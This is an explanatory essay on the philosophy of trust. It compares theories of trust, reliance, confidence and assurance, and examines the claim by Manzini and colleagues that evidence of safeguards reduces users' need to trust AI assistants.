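# Trust, evidence of trustworthiness, and whether safeguards reduce the need to trust AI

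## What is trust, and how does it differ from reliance and confidence?

Philosophers usually hold that to trust is to depend on someone who could let you down, and some of them infer that the more evidence and assurance you have, the less you need to trust. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) applies this inference to AI assistants. It argues that evidence of safeguards would reduce users' need for trust while raising their confidence that their expectations are well placed. In this kind of argument, the need for trust is whatever a person who depends on another must still accept without proof, check or guarantee. Judging the argument requires several concepts, some of which philosophers and sociologists define differently.

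### Trustor, trustee and task

Trust is an attitude that one party, the trustor, has toward another, the trustee. Usually it also concerns a task, as when A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. Philosophers call this relation between trustor, trustee and task three-place trust. Some replace the task with a valued possession or a whole domain, so that A trusts B with the car, or in medical matters.

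People also say simply that A trusts B. Most philosophers think this two-place trust is built up from the three-place kind. Katherine Hawley holds that trusting someone outright is just relying on her to meet whatever commitments she has. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any thought about what it trusts her to do, so a theory that covers infants has to start from two-place trust. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love and friendship. Hardly anyone, they argue, would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra by listing the things he loves her for. A defender of the majority view can reply that trust is unlike love in this respect, and the dispute remains open.

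The three-place form is more useful for questions about evidence, because evidence tends to bear on some tasks and not others. Years of keeping plants healthy are very little evidence that the neighbour can look after a child. Two-place trust still matters, because someone who trusts the neighbour outright may leave the daughter in the neighbour's care too.

The trustor expects the trustee to be competent to do the task and willing to do it. Competence includes more than technical skill. Trusting a friend to be honest, for example, assumes that the friend knows what honesty requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adds that the trustor must accept some vulnerability, meaning exposure to harm or betrayal if the trustee fails. Vulnerability goes with discretion, the trustee's freedom to do something other than what the trustor expects. For example, a babysitter alone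 in your flat has a lot of discretion.

*Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) defines an act of trust as one by which a person voluntarily becomes more exposed to what others do, for better and for worse. Its example is a theatregoer who asks a stranger to watch a coat on her seat while she goes to the restroom. If the stranger watches it, she keeps her seat and has nothing to carry, but if the stranger takes it, she is worse off than if she hadn't asked. Most philosophers define trust as an attitude rather than an act, and one can occur without the other. The theatregoer might leave her coat with a stranger she suspects because she has no time to do anything else.

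### Trust and reliance

To rely on something happening is to act on the supposition that it will. The philosopher Richard Holton describes reliance as planning around that supposition, which does not require certainty. You can rely on an old car to start even if you have doubts about it. Reliance therefore involves some risk, so risk alone cannot distinguish trust from reliance.

A common way to distinguish trust from reliance is to ask what reaction a failure would warrant. Hawley imagines a shelf that gives way under a vase. The owner relied on the shelf and may well feel disappointed, but it would make no sense to feel betrayed. A friend you trusted with a secret has betrayed you if they repeat it at a party. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this contrast between disappointment and betrayal in 1986. It also applies to how we depend on people, since someone can rely on another person's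 habits without trusting that person.

Hawley's best-known case shows how trust differs from reliance. A colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is a poor judge of quantities, and a co-worker relies on her for the leftovers. If nothing is left one day, he goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint, because she never committed to feeding him. Now suppose that the two enjoy eating together, she tells him what she plans to bring tomorrow, and he says how much he is looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing, he can reasonably expect an apology. His chances of getting lunch may be the same in both cases. On Hawley's account, the difference is that the colleague now has a commitment, while other philosophers point to goodwill or some other motive. On either view, someone can accurately predict what a person will do without trusting them to do it.

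The betrayal test has limits. It concerns which reaction would be fitting, not how people actually react, since they sometimes get angry even at their laptops. It also fits poorly when parents lend a teenager the car, half expecting misuse but hoping that the gesture will make the child more responsible. They seem to trust the child, yet a dented bumper would hardly be a betrayal. Some theories, which the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, do not try to separate trust from reliance. On these views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. Faulkner takes a middle position and allows two kinds of trust. One consists of reliance plus a prediction, and it can lead only to disappointment. The other can lead to betrayal because it includes the expectation that the trustee ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason.

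This disagreement affects the claim about safeguards. If trust is only a low estimate of risk, anything that lowers the estimate increases trust. Someone who thinks trust also requires some attitude toward the trustee can accept that a safeguard lowers the risk but deny that it increases trust.

### Trust without trustworthiness, and the reverse

Trustworthiness means deserving trust in some matter. It is a property of the trustee, while trust belongs to the trustor, so either can exist without the other.

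Graham (2021), in *Data for sale*, a paper on sharing medical records with companies, gives a case of trust without trustworthiness. A company reliably disciplines employees who commit sexual harassment, but does so only to avoid bad publicity. Its staff believe that management cares about their safety, and they trust the company on that basis. They are wrong about it, even though so far the company has done everything they expected. (A theory that asked only for dependable conduct would have to call the company trustworthy, which is one reason why many philosophers want more than that.)

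A person can also be trustworthy without being trusted. In the theatre example, the stranger in the next seat may be an honest person who would have guarded the coat, but the owner has no way of knowing this, so she takes it with her. Information that would have helped her decide, such as a mutual friend's word about the stranger, is evidence of trustworthiness. It can change her attitude without making the stranger any more or less honest.

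### Confidence and assurance

We depend on many people whose motives we know nothing about. A patient who first meets her surgeon on the morning of the operation doesn't know whether he cares about her or about medicine. She may still expect careful work, because a licensing body examined his training and a court could hold him liable for negligence. Graham calls this attitude confidence, or "assured reliance", which combines reliance with a belief about outside rules and mechanisms. Trust instead combines reliance with a belief about the trustee's motives or commitments. Manzini and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a doctor and a hospital.

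Graham illustrates confidence with a lawyer and a traffic light. A client can count on a lawyer who works only for money, because her degree and practising certificate are evidence of her competence and the client has legal remedies if she neglects the case. A driver goes through a green light because of the traffic rules, without judging the character of the drivers waiting on red. Confidence, like trust, can be misplaced or wrongly withheld. A customer may believe a home genetic test because he assumes, perhaps wrongly, that regulators keep unreliable tests off the market. Someone else may refuse a vaccine that strict regulation has made safe.

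According to Graham, such assurances reduce vulnerability and so remove the need for trust. He credits the idea of confidence mainly to sociologists, especially Niklas Luhmann. But Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, drew the distinction differently, by whether a person considers alternatives. You have confidence when you go for a walk on Sunday without seriously considering that a car might leave the road and hit you. The event is rare, and you would not know what else to do about it. When you buy a used car or hire a babysitter, you could avoid the risk by giving up the benefit. If you go ahead although the other person may disappoint you, you trust.

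When confidence fails, people blame something outside themselves, but when trust fails, they regret their own choice. Luhmann adds that trust arises only where the possible damage exceeds the advantage sought, since otherwise the decision is a calculation. Whether people have confidence or trust depends largely on how they see their situation. A patient may see a visit to the doctor as unavoidable, which makes it a case of confidence in the medical system, or as a risk they chose to run, which makes it a case of trust.

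The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi drew a third distinction, between trust and assurance, in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994). Assurance is the perception that a partner's incentives will lead the partner to cooperate. Trust is a bias, or systematic leaning, in how one evaluates incomplete information about a partner. A shopkeeper has assurance if she expects prompt delivery because the supplier would hate to lose a steady customer. She trusts the supplier if she expects it because she believes, on rather limited evidence, that he is honest.

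Luhmann asks whether the person chose the risk and Yamagishi asks what the expectation rests on, so they can classify the same case in opposite ways. Suppose the patient picks one surgeon out of three solely because his hospital dismisses surgeons with poor records. By Luhmann's standard she trusts him, since she took a risk she could have avoided and will regret her choice if it goes badly. By Yamagishi's standard she has assurance rather than trust. Now suppose a citizen expects her government to avoid war because she believes its members are decent people, and she never considers living elsewhere. Luhmann would call that confidence, but in Yamagishi's terms it looks much more like trust.

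Graham's notion of confidence is closer to Yamagishi's assurance than to the Luhmann passage behind it, although assurance can come from a private interest, like the supplier's, without any law or regulator. The difference matters for the claim about safeguards because Graham treats confidence as a replacement for trust, while Luhmann expressly denied that more confidence means people need less trust. He thought an increasingly complex society may require more of both, since people need confidence in money to take part in the economy and trust to choose where to invest it, though he accepted that each can partly replace the other. Luhmann meant something different by both words, so his denial does not refute Graham, but he gives no direct support to the idea that assurance makes trust unnecessary.

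Yamagishi's 1994 study of trust and assurance was based on the assumption that networks of committed partners, which assure cooperation, play a larger part in Japanese society than in American society. If so, Japanese people should have less occasion to trust outsiders. A questionnaire of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents supported most of the study's predictions. The Americans trusted people in general more, and the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. These results fit the idea that assurance takes the place of trust, but a comparison of two countries cannot establish it, since Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

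Yamagishi and colleagues describe a laboratory game that measures trust separately from cooperation. It is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the variant, a player also decides how much to stake on the partner, and the size of the stake measures trust. In one version, a player initially stands to gain 10 if both cooperate and to lose 30 if she cooperates and the partner defects. If she raises her stake by one step, the gain becomes 11 and the loss becomes 33.

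Terai, Morita and Yamagishi, in *Trust and assurance of cooperation in ongoing relations*, ran two experiments of this type in 2003, with 70participants in all. Players cooperated 95.1 percent of the time while the game was repeating and defection could hurt them in later rounds, but only half cooperated in the final game, when it could not. Most players still trusted a partner who had cooperated earlier. They seem to have taken behaviour produced by the incentives as evidence of good character. The sample is small and the setting artificial, but the result suggests that people may not keep trust and assurance apart in practice, even when theorists define them clearly.

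### Two senses of justified trust

Trust can be called justified because it is reasonable given the trustor's evidence, or because the trustee deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "justified" only for the first sense and "well-grounded" for the second, which is clearer. Readers may have every reason to believe a scientist's published results until someone discovers that the scientist falsified the data. Until then their trust was justified, but it was never well-grounded. A traveller who hands his wallet to the first person he meets at the station has no such justification, though his trust is well-grounded if that person happens to be honest.

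Manzini and colleagues recognise both senses. They write that what ultimately matters is whether the trustee is in fact trustworthy, but they define justified trust by the evidence because people have to act on the evidence they have. They depart from this definition when they set out what would make trust in an AI assistant justified, because they list facts about the assistant and its developer, whether or not a user has any evidence of them. Their definition is also permissive, in that good evidence gives a user a positive reason to trust the assistant but does not oblige them to.

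## What do the main theories of trust count as evidence that someone is trustworthy?

Trust is justified when it is reasonable given the trustor's evidence. Nearly all philosophers think a trustworthy person must be competent and willing to do what she is trusted to do, but they disagree about whether her reasons for being willing matter. They therefore also disagree about whether a safeguard can be evidence of trustworthiness.

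Suppose you leave your house keys with a neighbour while you go abroad for a month. A week later you learn that the residents' association had her sign a contract. She must pay the association $1,000 if she lends the keys to anyone or enters without good reason, and its caretaker checks the house every Friday. You now have more reason to expect that the house will be safe, but whether you also have more reason to think the neighbour trustworthy depends on what trust is.

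### Goodwill

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier argues that trusting people means relying on their good will toward you. Her first definition of trust is accepted vulnerability to possible but unexpected ill will. She considers a shop after someone has poisoned the food on its shelves. You may have no choice but to keep buying there, and you may count on the new security guards to deter another poisoning. You then still rely on your fellow shoppers, but you no longer trust them, because you aren't relying on their good will. Habits, fear and motives that have nothing to do with you can all make a person predictable without making her someone you trust.

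Baier also makes discretion central to trust. To trust someone is to let her take care of something you value and to leave her some freedom in deciding how. For instance, we let a plumber decide how to clear the drains. This freedom makes the help useful, but it also lets a trustee do harm that nobody notices, or pass off harm as an honest mistake.

On this theory, evidence of trustworthiness is evidence about what the trustee cares about. Baier thinks the best reason for confidence in someone is that what you have entrusted to them is a good for both of you, and the best reason to believe that is that they love you. She also accepts reasons other than love. A child who feels less loved than her siblings can still see that her parents want her to be healthy and successful, even if partly out of pride. Similarly, you might know that your neighbour is fond of you, or that she has always hated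 the thought of burglars on the street.

Baier uses the example of an old-fashioned marriage to discuss penalties. A husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife, who would face poverty and the loss of her children if she failed him. As long as she has some sympathy for his aims, he can trust her and also count on her fear. Once he concludes that only fear keeps her to her duties, he no longer trusts her and merely relies on his power to threaten her. He would then be wise to leave her almost no discretion, since she could use it against him.

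By the same reasoning, the neighbour's contract shows only that she will probably comply. You can still trust her, because trust often comes mixed with other kinds of reliance, but you need other grounds for trusting her. The contract also covers only what the association thought of. If a pipe bursts and the rules do not mention floods, a neighbour who wishes you well will go in, while one who cares only about the $1,000 may stay out. Baier calls trust between parties to a contract a limit case of trust, in which people take fewer risks for the sake of lesser goods.

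The caretaker's visits reveal little about the neighbour's motives, since she knows when he is coming. The contract is some evidence of good will if she asked for it herself to put your mind at rest, but not if the association insisted on it. In a later article, quoted in *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA), Baier argued that only people with limited knowledge of others, and usually even less control over them, can trust them, so an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not.

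Baier also proposes a test for when a trust relationship is morally decent. The relationship is bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew they were being relied on. If the neighbour learned that you were counting only on her fear of the fine, she might start looking for things the caretaker would miss, whereas learning that you were counting on her kindness would probably make her kinder. Baier accepts, though, that fear plays a proper part when we trust strangers not to commit open crimes.

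Karen Jones revised the goodwill theory in 1996. Under her definition, which Cogley quotes in full in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, you trust someone when you are optimistic that her good will and competence will extend to your dealings with her, and you expect her to be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that you are counting on her. That thought need not outweigh everything else, but you don't trust her if you think other considerations will reliably override it. This expectation narrows what counts as evidence. Knowing that your neighbour is generally kind is no longer enough, but it would help to know that she once cut short a weekend away because someone was depending on her. The prospect of a fine is not evidence of this kind, because it would move her just as much if she had never thought about you.

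Con artists are a problem for both versions. Cogley's example is Bernie Madoff, the American financier who defrauded his investors. Madoff might tell a victim that a deal will collapse without her money, and correctly expect that she will be moved because he is counting on her. He meets Jones's conditions for trusting her, but he would not be entitled to feel betrayed if she refused. Cogley answers that a person who trusts must also believe she is entitled to rely on the other's good will, as friends and spouses usually are. With this addition, evidence about the relationship matters as well as evidence about the person. For example, it matters whether the neighbour willingly took the keys or found them on her doormat.

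Others object that good will is not necessary for trust, because we trust strangers without supposing that they feel anything for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, which is to broaden "good will" to include conscientiousness. A neighbour who keeps her agreements simply because she made them would then count as having good will, and her record with other contracts would be evidence of it. But Jones later worried that such a broad term covers almost any positive motive, including motives not directed at the trustor, and she gave up the theory.

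### Encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin (2002) argues that self-interest can be what makes a person trustworthy. A trustworthy person wants to maintain her relationship with you, so she "encapsulates" your interests, treating them as part of her own. You trust her when you can reasonably expect her to do so. The theory is attractive because it covers the many people about whom we know little except where their interests lie. Yamagishi would have described much of what Hardin calls trust as assurance.

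Evidence of trustworthiness here is mostly facts about what the trustee stands to gain or lose, such as that the neighbour plans to stay on the street for years, or that she needs you to feed her cat in August. The penalty can also give you a reason to trust her, because it gives her a stake in keeping your house safe. The Friday visits strengthen that reason by making her more likely to face the penalty if she doesn't.

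Hardin's trustee, however, is moved by the wish to keep up a relationship with the trustor, and here the fine would go to the association. If the neighbour were about to move to another city, the fine would still keep her out of your house but would give her no reason to care about anything else you want. The contract supports trust in Hardin's sense most clearly when, by breaking it, she would also lose something she shares with you, such as an arrangement to look after each other's homes.

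The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a stronger objection to Hardin's account. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. They have an interest in not being objectified, but he can safely ignore it as long as they don't find out. He has encapsulated enough of their interests to keep the relationship going, so on Hardin's account he seems to be trustworthy, though the women would be unlikely to agree if they knew his motive.

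A defender of Hardin could reply that trust concerns particular matters, and that the employer is trustworthy about wages but not about respect. This only partly answers the objection. An employee who found out why her boss paid her on time might still expect her wages but object to saying that she trusted him to pay them. If so, Hardin has described a useful kind of reliability, and the neighbour's fine is evidence of that reliability.

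### The participant stance

Richard Holton's 1994 theory requires no particular motive. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, explains it through a drama-class exercise that Holton discusses. One student stands in a circle with her eyes closed while the others spin her around until she is disoriented. She then lets herself fall backward, and they catch her. Before falling, she seems to decide whether to trust them, and Holton thinks she can decide to trust them even if she is quite unsure that they will catch her.

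In his view, this is trust because she relies on them from the participant stance. The idea comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who pointed out that we feel resentment and gratitude toward people but not toward objects. Taking the participant stance toward someone means regarding them as a responsible person, toward whom such feelings are appropriate. If the students let her fall, she will resent it in a way she would not resent a badly placed mattress.

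On this theory, trust does not require evidence of trustworthiness, since the student can decide to trust while in doubt. Evidence still bears on whether the decision is sensible. The neighbour's contract bears on this too, because it makes relying on her safer, whatever her motive. But it adds nothing to the stance, since you already regarded her as a responsible adult. It could even weaken the stance if you came to see her as someone to control with fines.

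Holton wanted his theory to exclude tricksters, who rely on their victims without being ready to feel betrayed by them. Cogley doubts that it does, because a trickster can regard his victim as a fully responsible person and still have no right to her help.

*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* contains a different objection, which applies to Baier as well as Holton. Practical reasons can justify relying on someone, but they are not reasons to trust them. If a friend offered you $50 to leave the keys with your neighbour, you would have a reason to rely on the neighbour, but no more reason to trust her than before. Holton could answer that the student in the circle seems to decide to trust her classmates for practical reasons, such as the good of the group. Whether she really trusts them depends on whether trust is a belief.

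### Commitment

Katherine Hawley thought that philosophers had neglected distrust. A colleague who happens to bring too much lunch to work does not become untrustworthy on the day she brings just enough, so it must be possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. According to Metapsychology's review of Hawley's book *How To Be Trustworthy*, she holds that you trust someone with a task if you think she has committed herself to it and you count on her to keep that commitment. You distrust her if you think she has committed herself but do not count on her to follow through. If there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate.

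*Trusting What Ought to Happen* recounts how Hawley used this point against Hardin. You know that an honourable foe does not take your interests as her own, but you do not distrust her for that, which is hard to explain on Hardin's theory. Hawley can explain it by saying that your foe never committed herself to serving your interests. You might well distrust her if she agreed to a truce and you expected her to break it.

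In Hawley's view, trustworthy people live up to their commitments, whatever their motive. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) recommends the same approach for politics, over theories that require the trusted person to respond to the trustor's dependence. Under the commitment approach, a voter can trust a minister to keep a pledge without guessing how the minister feels about voters. Kelsall has since proposed a commitment theory in which trust doesn't require reliance, so you could presumably trust a neighbour without ever giving her your keys.

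On Hawley's theory, the neighbour's contract counts as evidence in two ways. It shows that she has a commitment, which you might have been unsure of if she had only nodded when you handed her the keys, and the fine makes her more likely to meet it. A record of keeping her word when nobody could make her would be better evidence, because you could also use it to predict how she will act after the contract runs out.

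Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* describes a case that is a problem for Hawley's theory, in which motives matter little. Someone does what you trusted her to do, but only because she was coerced. Hinchman thinks she has betrayed your trust even though she has not disappointed it. Similarly, if your neighbour would have lent your keys to anyone who asked and held back only because of the $1,000, you might well feel betrayed on learning this, although nothing happened to your house. Hawley's defenders could reply that commitments between neighbours or friends often cover more than outward conduct, and that your neighbour's commitment implicitly included some concern for your home. This reply is plausible for friends, but it makes much of what Baier wanted from good will part of the commitment. It would be harder to defend for a purely commercial arrangement, where feeling betrayed also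 seems out of place.

### An unquestioning attitude

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), starts from a use of the word "trust" that the other theories set aside, as when climbers say they trust their ropes. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold and is thinking about the next move. On Nguyen's account, to trust something to perform is to have an attitude of not questioning whether it will. He argues that we need this attitude because we have too little time and attention to examine everything we depend on. So we let some people and things work almost as parts of ourselves, just as we use our own memory without checking it at every step.

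One worry about Nguyen's view is that people also fail to question things that have never crossed their minds. Luhmann's Sunday walker does not ask whether a car will leave the road, but it seems odd to say that she trusts every driver in town. Nguyen answers that trust involves a settled tendency to accept that something will perform and to set aside questions about it when they come up. The student in the circle is a different counterexample, because she is full of questions as she falls. Nguyen can allow that she trusts in some other sense, since he does not claim to describe the only kind of trust.

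On this view, anything that makes it reasonable to stop questioning someone would count as evidence, including a long record, a test or the word of a competent inspector. Motives matter only so far as they affect performance. The fine and the caretaker's visits therefore count, and may let you enjoy your month abroad without thinking about the keys. But a safeguard that justifies an unquestioning attitude can also disturb it. News of the contract might make you wonder why the association thought it needed one.

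### Is trust a belief?

These theories differ about what the trustor expects and about whether she has to believe it will happen. In a doxastic theory, trust is a kind of belief or requires one. In the simplest version, if you trust your neighbour to look after the keys, you believe that she will.

Hieronymi argues for a doxastic account, on which trust is a kind of belief. Trusting your neighbour with your keys may build up a friendship or spare their feelings, but these advantages have no bearing on whether they will look after the keys. People cannot believe something for reasons that they think have no bearing on its truth. Hieronymi concludes that the more you need such advantages to get yourself to trust someone, the less you trust them.

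She supports this with the example of two friends who have arranged to meet at a restaurant to plan an event. During the day, the first learns that other friends of the second are celebrating a promotion elsewhere that evening, and begins to doubt that the second will come. The first goes anyway, and the second turns up. On hearing the story, the second would probably be more troubled by the doubt than impressed by the decision to come. If the second had failed to appear several times before, we might say that the first "decided to trust" her, but only because nobody could reasonably expect more.

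Hieronymi therefore finds two possible states of mind in the drama circle. The student may believe the others will catch her, in which case any fear is irrational and she can calm it by recalling that they always do. Or she may be in real doubt and tell herself that the fall is worth the risk. Hieronymi calls this entrusting, and thinks it falls short of full trust. You can entrust your body or your keys to someone despite your doubts, but you cannot entrust your beliefs that way. If a friend accused of a serious mistake asks you to trust her word that she is innocent, she wants you to believe her, not just give her the benefit of the doubt.

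On the simplest doxastic account, any evidence that the neighbour will do what you rely on her to do is a reason to trust her, so the fine is a good reason. The fine also supports what Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls predictive trust, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. Hieronymi's view is more demanding. If you believe your friend only because her statements have usually turned out to be true, you are treating her as you would a good thermometer. Even believing that she is trustworthy is not enough, since a trickster could believe that about his victim and exploit it. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that when you trust your friend's word, you accept her assurance and hold her responsible for its truth. By this standard, the fine supports the belief that your house is safe but does not make that belief a trusting one.

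Defenders of non-doxastic accounts, including Jones, Faulkner and Judith Baker, deny that trust requires belief, on the grounds that the two respond differently to evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Faulkner sees a tension between acting on trust and acting on evidence, and thinks that someone who needs evidence before she believes you will do what she is relying on you to do does not really trust you. Baker argues that trusting a friend can require you to ignore evidence of the friend's guilt, whereas belief never requires this. Jones explains the difference by treating trust as an emotional attitude of optimism, which affects how we interpret what people do. Shakespeare's Othello, for example, trusts Iago and so misses signs of malice that are obvious to the audience.

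Cogley is not persuaded by the Othello example, because beliefs can bias our judgment as well as emotions can. In the halo effect, for instance, a good general opinion of someone leads people to see particular virtues in them. Arnon Keren, another defender of doxastic accounts, explains trust's resistance to evidence by the reasons trust gives us. If you think someone is trustworthy, you believe you have a reason not to act on your own calculation of the risks, and so not to take certain precautions against them. Keren can therefore accept that people who trust someone pay less attention to some evidence, while still holding that they have a belief about that person.

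What philosophers call therapeutic trust is a more serious difficulty for the view that trust requires belief. An example is parents who lend a teenager the car in the hope of making the child more responsible. If the parents really do trust the teenager while half expecting misuse, then trust does not require belief, and a shortage of evidence does not rule it out.

Defenders of doxastic accounts can use Hieronymi's distinction to reply that the parents entrust the teenager with the car without fully trusting the teenager. Cogley describes a similar case, in which a woman whose husband has admitted to affairs decides not to keep checking on him because the strain would upset their children. She takes a gamble on him, but it would be odd to say that she therefore trusts him. The reply works well for her, since all she hopes for from her decision is some peace at home. It is less convincing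 for the parents, who are appealing to the teenager to live up to being entrusted with the car. On Jones's definition, the thought that someone is counting on you is what should move you, and the parents are trying to bring about that response. A large fine for scratching the car might protect it but defeat this purpose, because the teenager could then drive carefully to avoid paying.

Doxastic accounts are better at distinguishing trust from wishful thinking. Suppose you lend £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repaying debts, and you feel oddly hopeful this time. A doxastic theorist can say that you don't trust the relative, because you don't believe the money will come back. If trust is a form of optimism, it is harder to explain why your hope isn't trust.

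J. Adam Carter proposes a performance account of trust that leaves the question of belief open. He compares trusting to an archer's shot, which succeeds only if it hits the target. On his account, an attitude counts as trust because it succeeds if, and only if, the trustee takes care of the matter as entrusted. If you trust a friend with a secret and the friend tells someone, your trust fails, however good your evidence was. The contract makes your trust in the neighbour more likely to succeed, though whether success through fear fully counts depends on how much "as entrusted" requires.

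Applied to the neighbour and her contract, the five main theories give the following answers.

| Theory | What the trustor expects | What counts as evidence | Do penalties and audits count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, Jones) | The neighbour will act out of good will; for Jones, she will also be moved because you are counting on her | What she cares about, and how she has treated people who depended on her | Not in themselves, since they show only that she will comply; volunteering for them may show good will |
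| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | She will treat your interests as part of her own in order to keep up the relationship | What she would gain or lose by looking after your interests | Yes, most clearly when a breach would also damage her relationship with you |
| Participant stance (Holton) | You rely on her to perform, and would be ready to resent a failure | Signs that she is a responsible person and that relying on her is sensible | They make reliance safer but do not support the stance |
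| Commitment (Hawley) | She will meet a commitment that she has | Her promises and her record of keeping them | Yes; the contract shows a commitment, and the penalty makes her likelier to meet it |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | She will perform, and you do not question it | Anything that makes it reasonable to stop asking | Yes, unless they lead you to start asking again |

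## Who says that safeguards reduce the need for trust, and who disagrees?

The neighbour's contract makes it safer to leave her your keys, whichever theory of trust is correct. Manzini and colleagues further claim that evidence of safeguards leaves users of AI assistants with less need to trust, and they present this as a lesson from the philosophy of trust. The idea has a long history, but older writers drew different conclusions from it, and the central step does not appear in the one work the paper cites for it.

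### The claim and its premises

Manzini and colleagues do not set out their argument as a list, but it has roughly these steps:

1. To trust someone is to expect them to be competent and willing to do something, when you cannot be certain that they will and they could let you down.
2. The more evidence you have for these expectations, the more certain you can be of them.
3. So the more evidence you have, the less you need to trust.
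4. Users expect AI assistants and their developers to be competent and aligned, that is, able to do what users expect and acting in line with users' interests and values.
5. Evidence that developers and outside bodies have put effective safeguards in place supports those expectations.
6. So this evidence reduces users' need for trust, while making them more confident that their expectations are well placed.

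They call step 3 an inverse relationship between certainty and the need for trust. They add that evidence and documentation "can largely replace" the need for direct trust in developers in certain cases. Suppose a developer says that its assistant never passes users' medical questions to advertisers. If the developer also publishes evidence that shows this, users no longer have to take its word. The claims must be precise enough that someone could show them to be false. Developers also tend to write such evidence for regulators and specialists, so someone has to explain it to the public.

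They also accept that no evidence can make the behaviour of AI assistants certain, because the assistants are complex, opaque and partly autonomous. Documentation is therefore a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof, and users will always need some trust. The fact that safeguards sometimes fail therefore doesn't undermine their argument.

The third step is the weakest. If trust requires uncertainty, then complete certainty leaves no room for trust, but it doesn't follow that every piece of evidence short of certainty reduces the need for trust. Similarly, a ship needs water to float, but it doesn't float any less when the tide drops by a foot. The step is much more plausible if the need for trust means whatever you must still accept without proof, check or guarantee, because each new guarantee then leaves you with less to accept. But it is less obvious that other evidence, such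 as a friend's good opinion of the trustee, has the same effect.

### Simmel and O'Neill on complete knowledge

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) stated a version of the idea in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*. He describes trust as a hypothesis about someone's future conduct that is sure enough to act on. (His translator calls this both "trust" and "confidence", which Graham treats as distinct.) He argues that a person who trusts has partial knowledge of the other, since trust would be unnecessary with full knowledge and impossible with none.

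The remark about ignorance complicates the inverse relationship between knowledge and trust. If you cannot trust someone you know nothing about, the first things you learn about them make trust possible, and only later could further knowledge begin to replace it. Simmel does not say at what point this change happens. He thinks the mixture of knowledge and ignorance on which people will act varies with the historical period, the interests at stake and the individuals.

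One of his examples suggests that knowledge and trust can grow together. A merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay. Before taking the same man as a business partner, the merchant has to know his moral standards, how easy he is to get on with, and whether he is daring or prudent. The merchant knows far more about his partner than about his other customers, but it would be strange to conclude that he trusts his partner less.

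Simmel also argued that institutions can take the place of personal knowledge. When modern merchants, scholars or party leaders deal with each other, custom, institutions and public opinion make their conduct so predictable that each needs only a few outward facts about the other. In simpler societies, people had to know much more about each other's character. Relying on institutions in this way resembles what Graham calls confidence, and he names Simmel among the sociologists who developed that idea. Yet Simmel thought modern people depend on the honesty of others much more than their ancestors did, because they can check so little of what they rely on. Most scientists, for example, have to use countless results that they have not verified.

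Simmel thought no one could fully know another person, since that would mean knowing their every thought and feeling. In a footnote, he set aside faith in a person, a kind of trust that has nothing to do with knowledge and can survive even proof that the person does not deserve it. He thought this faith probably exists in a pure form only in religion, but that ordinary trust probably contains some of it. If so, evidence cannot replace that part of trust, because that part does not depend on evidence.

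The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) says in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, an extract from her BBC Reith Lectures, that we don't need to trust where we have guarantees or proofs. In the BBC's text of the lecture, she adds that trust is then redundant, and that nobody has to take it on trust that 5 × 11 = 55 or that they are alive.

O'Neill was arguing that we cannot do without trust, although this remark on its own sounds like the claim about AI assistants. Her examples are things we can know whatever other people decide to do. When we depend on other people, she says, guarantees are always incomplete, and even the measures that enforce agreements ultimately rest on trust. The practical problem is therefore to place trust well, and she asks what evidence we need to do that. Evidence that falls short of proof helps us decide whom to trust, but it does not replace trust.

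O'Neill also found no sign that the safeguards of her own time had restored trust. British public services had gone through two decades of new targets, audits and reporting requirements, and people said they trusted those services less than before. She did not take the polls at face value, because people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. Her finding does not contradict the claim of Manzini and colleagues, since a safeguard could reduce the need for trust without making anyone more trusting.

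### What the cited works say

Manzini and colleagues cite only an article by the ethicist Angeliki Kerasidou for the inverse relationship between evidence and the need to trust. In *Trust me, I'm a researcher!* (2016), Kerasidou asks whether people who take part in medical research need to trust researchers, and whether more regulation increases their trust. She never says in the main text that people with more evidence have less need to trust.

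The closest phrase to the claim that safeguards reduce the need for trust is a "reverse relationship between regulations and trust", which Kerasidou finds implied in two other writers. The sociologist Susan Shapiro observed that insurance against dishonesty discourages organisations from policing themselves, which makes abuses more likely. The philosopher Philip Pettit feared that research ethics committees would corrupt researchers' professional integrity. Both worry that regulation makes people behave worse. If they are right, patients in a closely regulated trial face less trustworthy researchers, which is different from having less need to trust them.

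Kerasidou also considers an idea closer to the AI paper's: if rules and penalties could ensure that everyone complied, it could only be good that people no longer had to trust each other. She doesn't reject this claim, but she denies that medical research meets its condition. People in drug trials risk their health, and people who give DNA to a research collection usually agree to unspecified future uses by researchers nobody can yet name. She argues that no system of control makes up for this vulnerability, so participants still need to believe that researchers have good will toward them.

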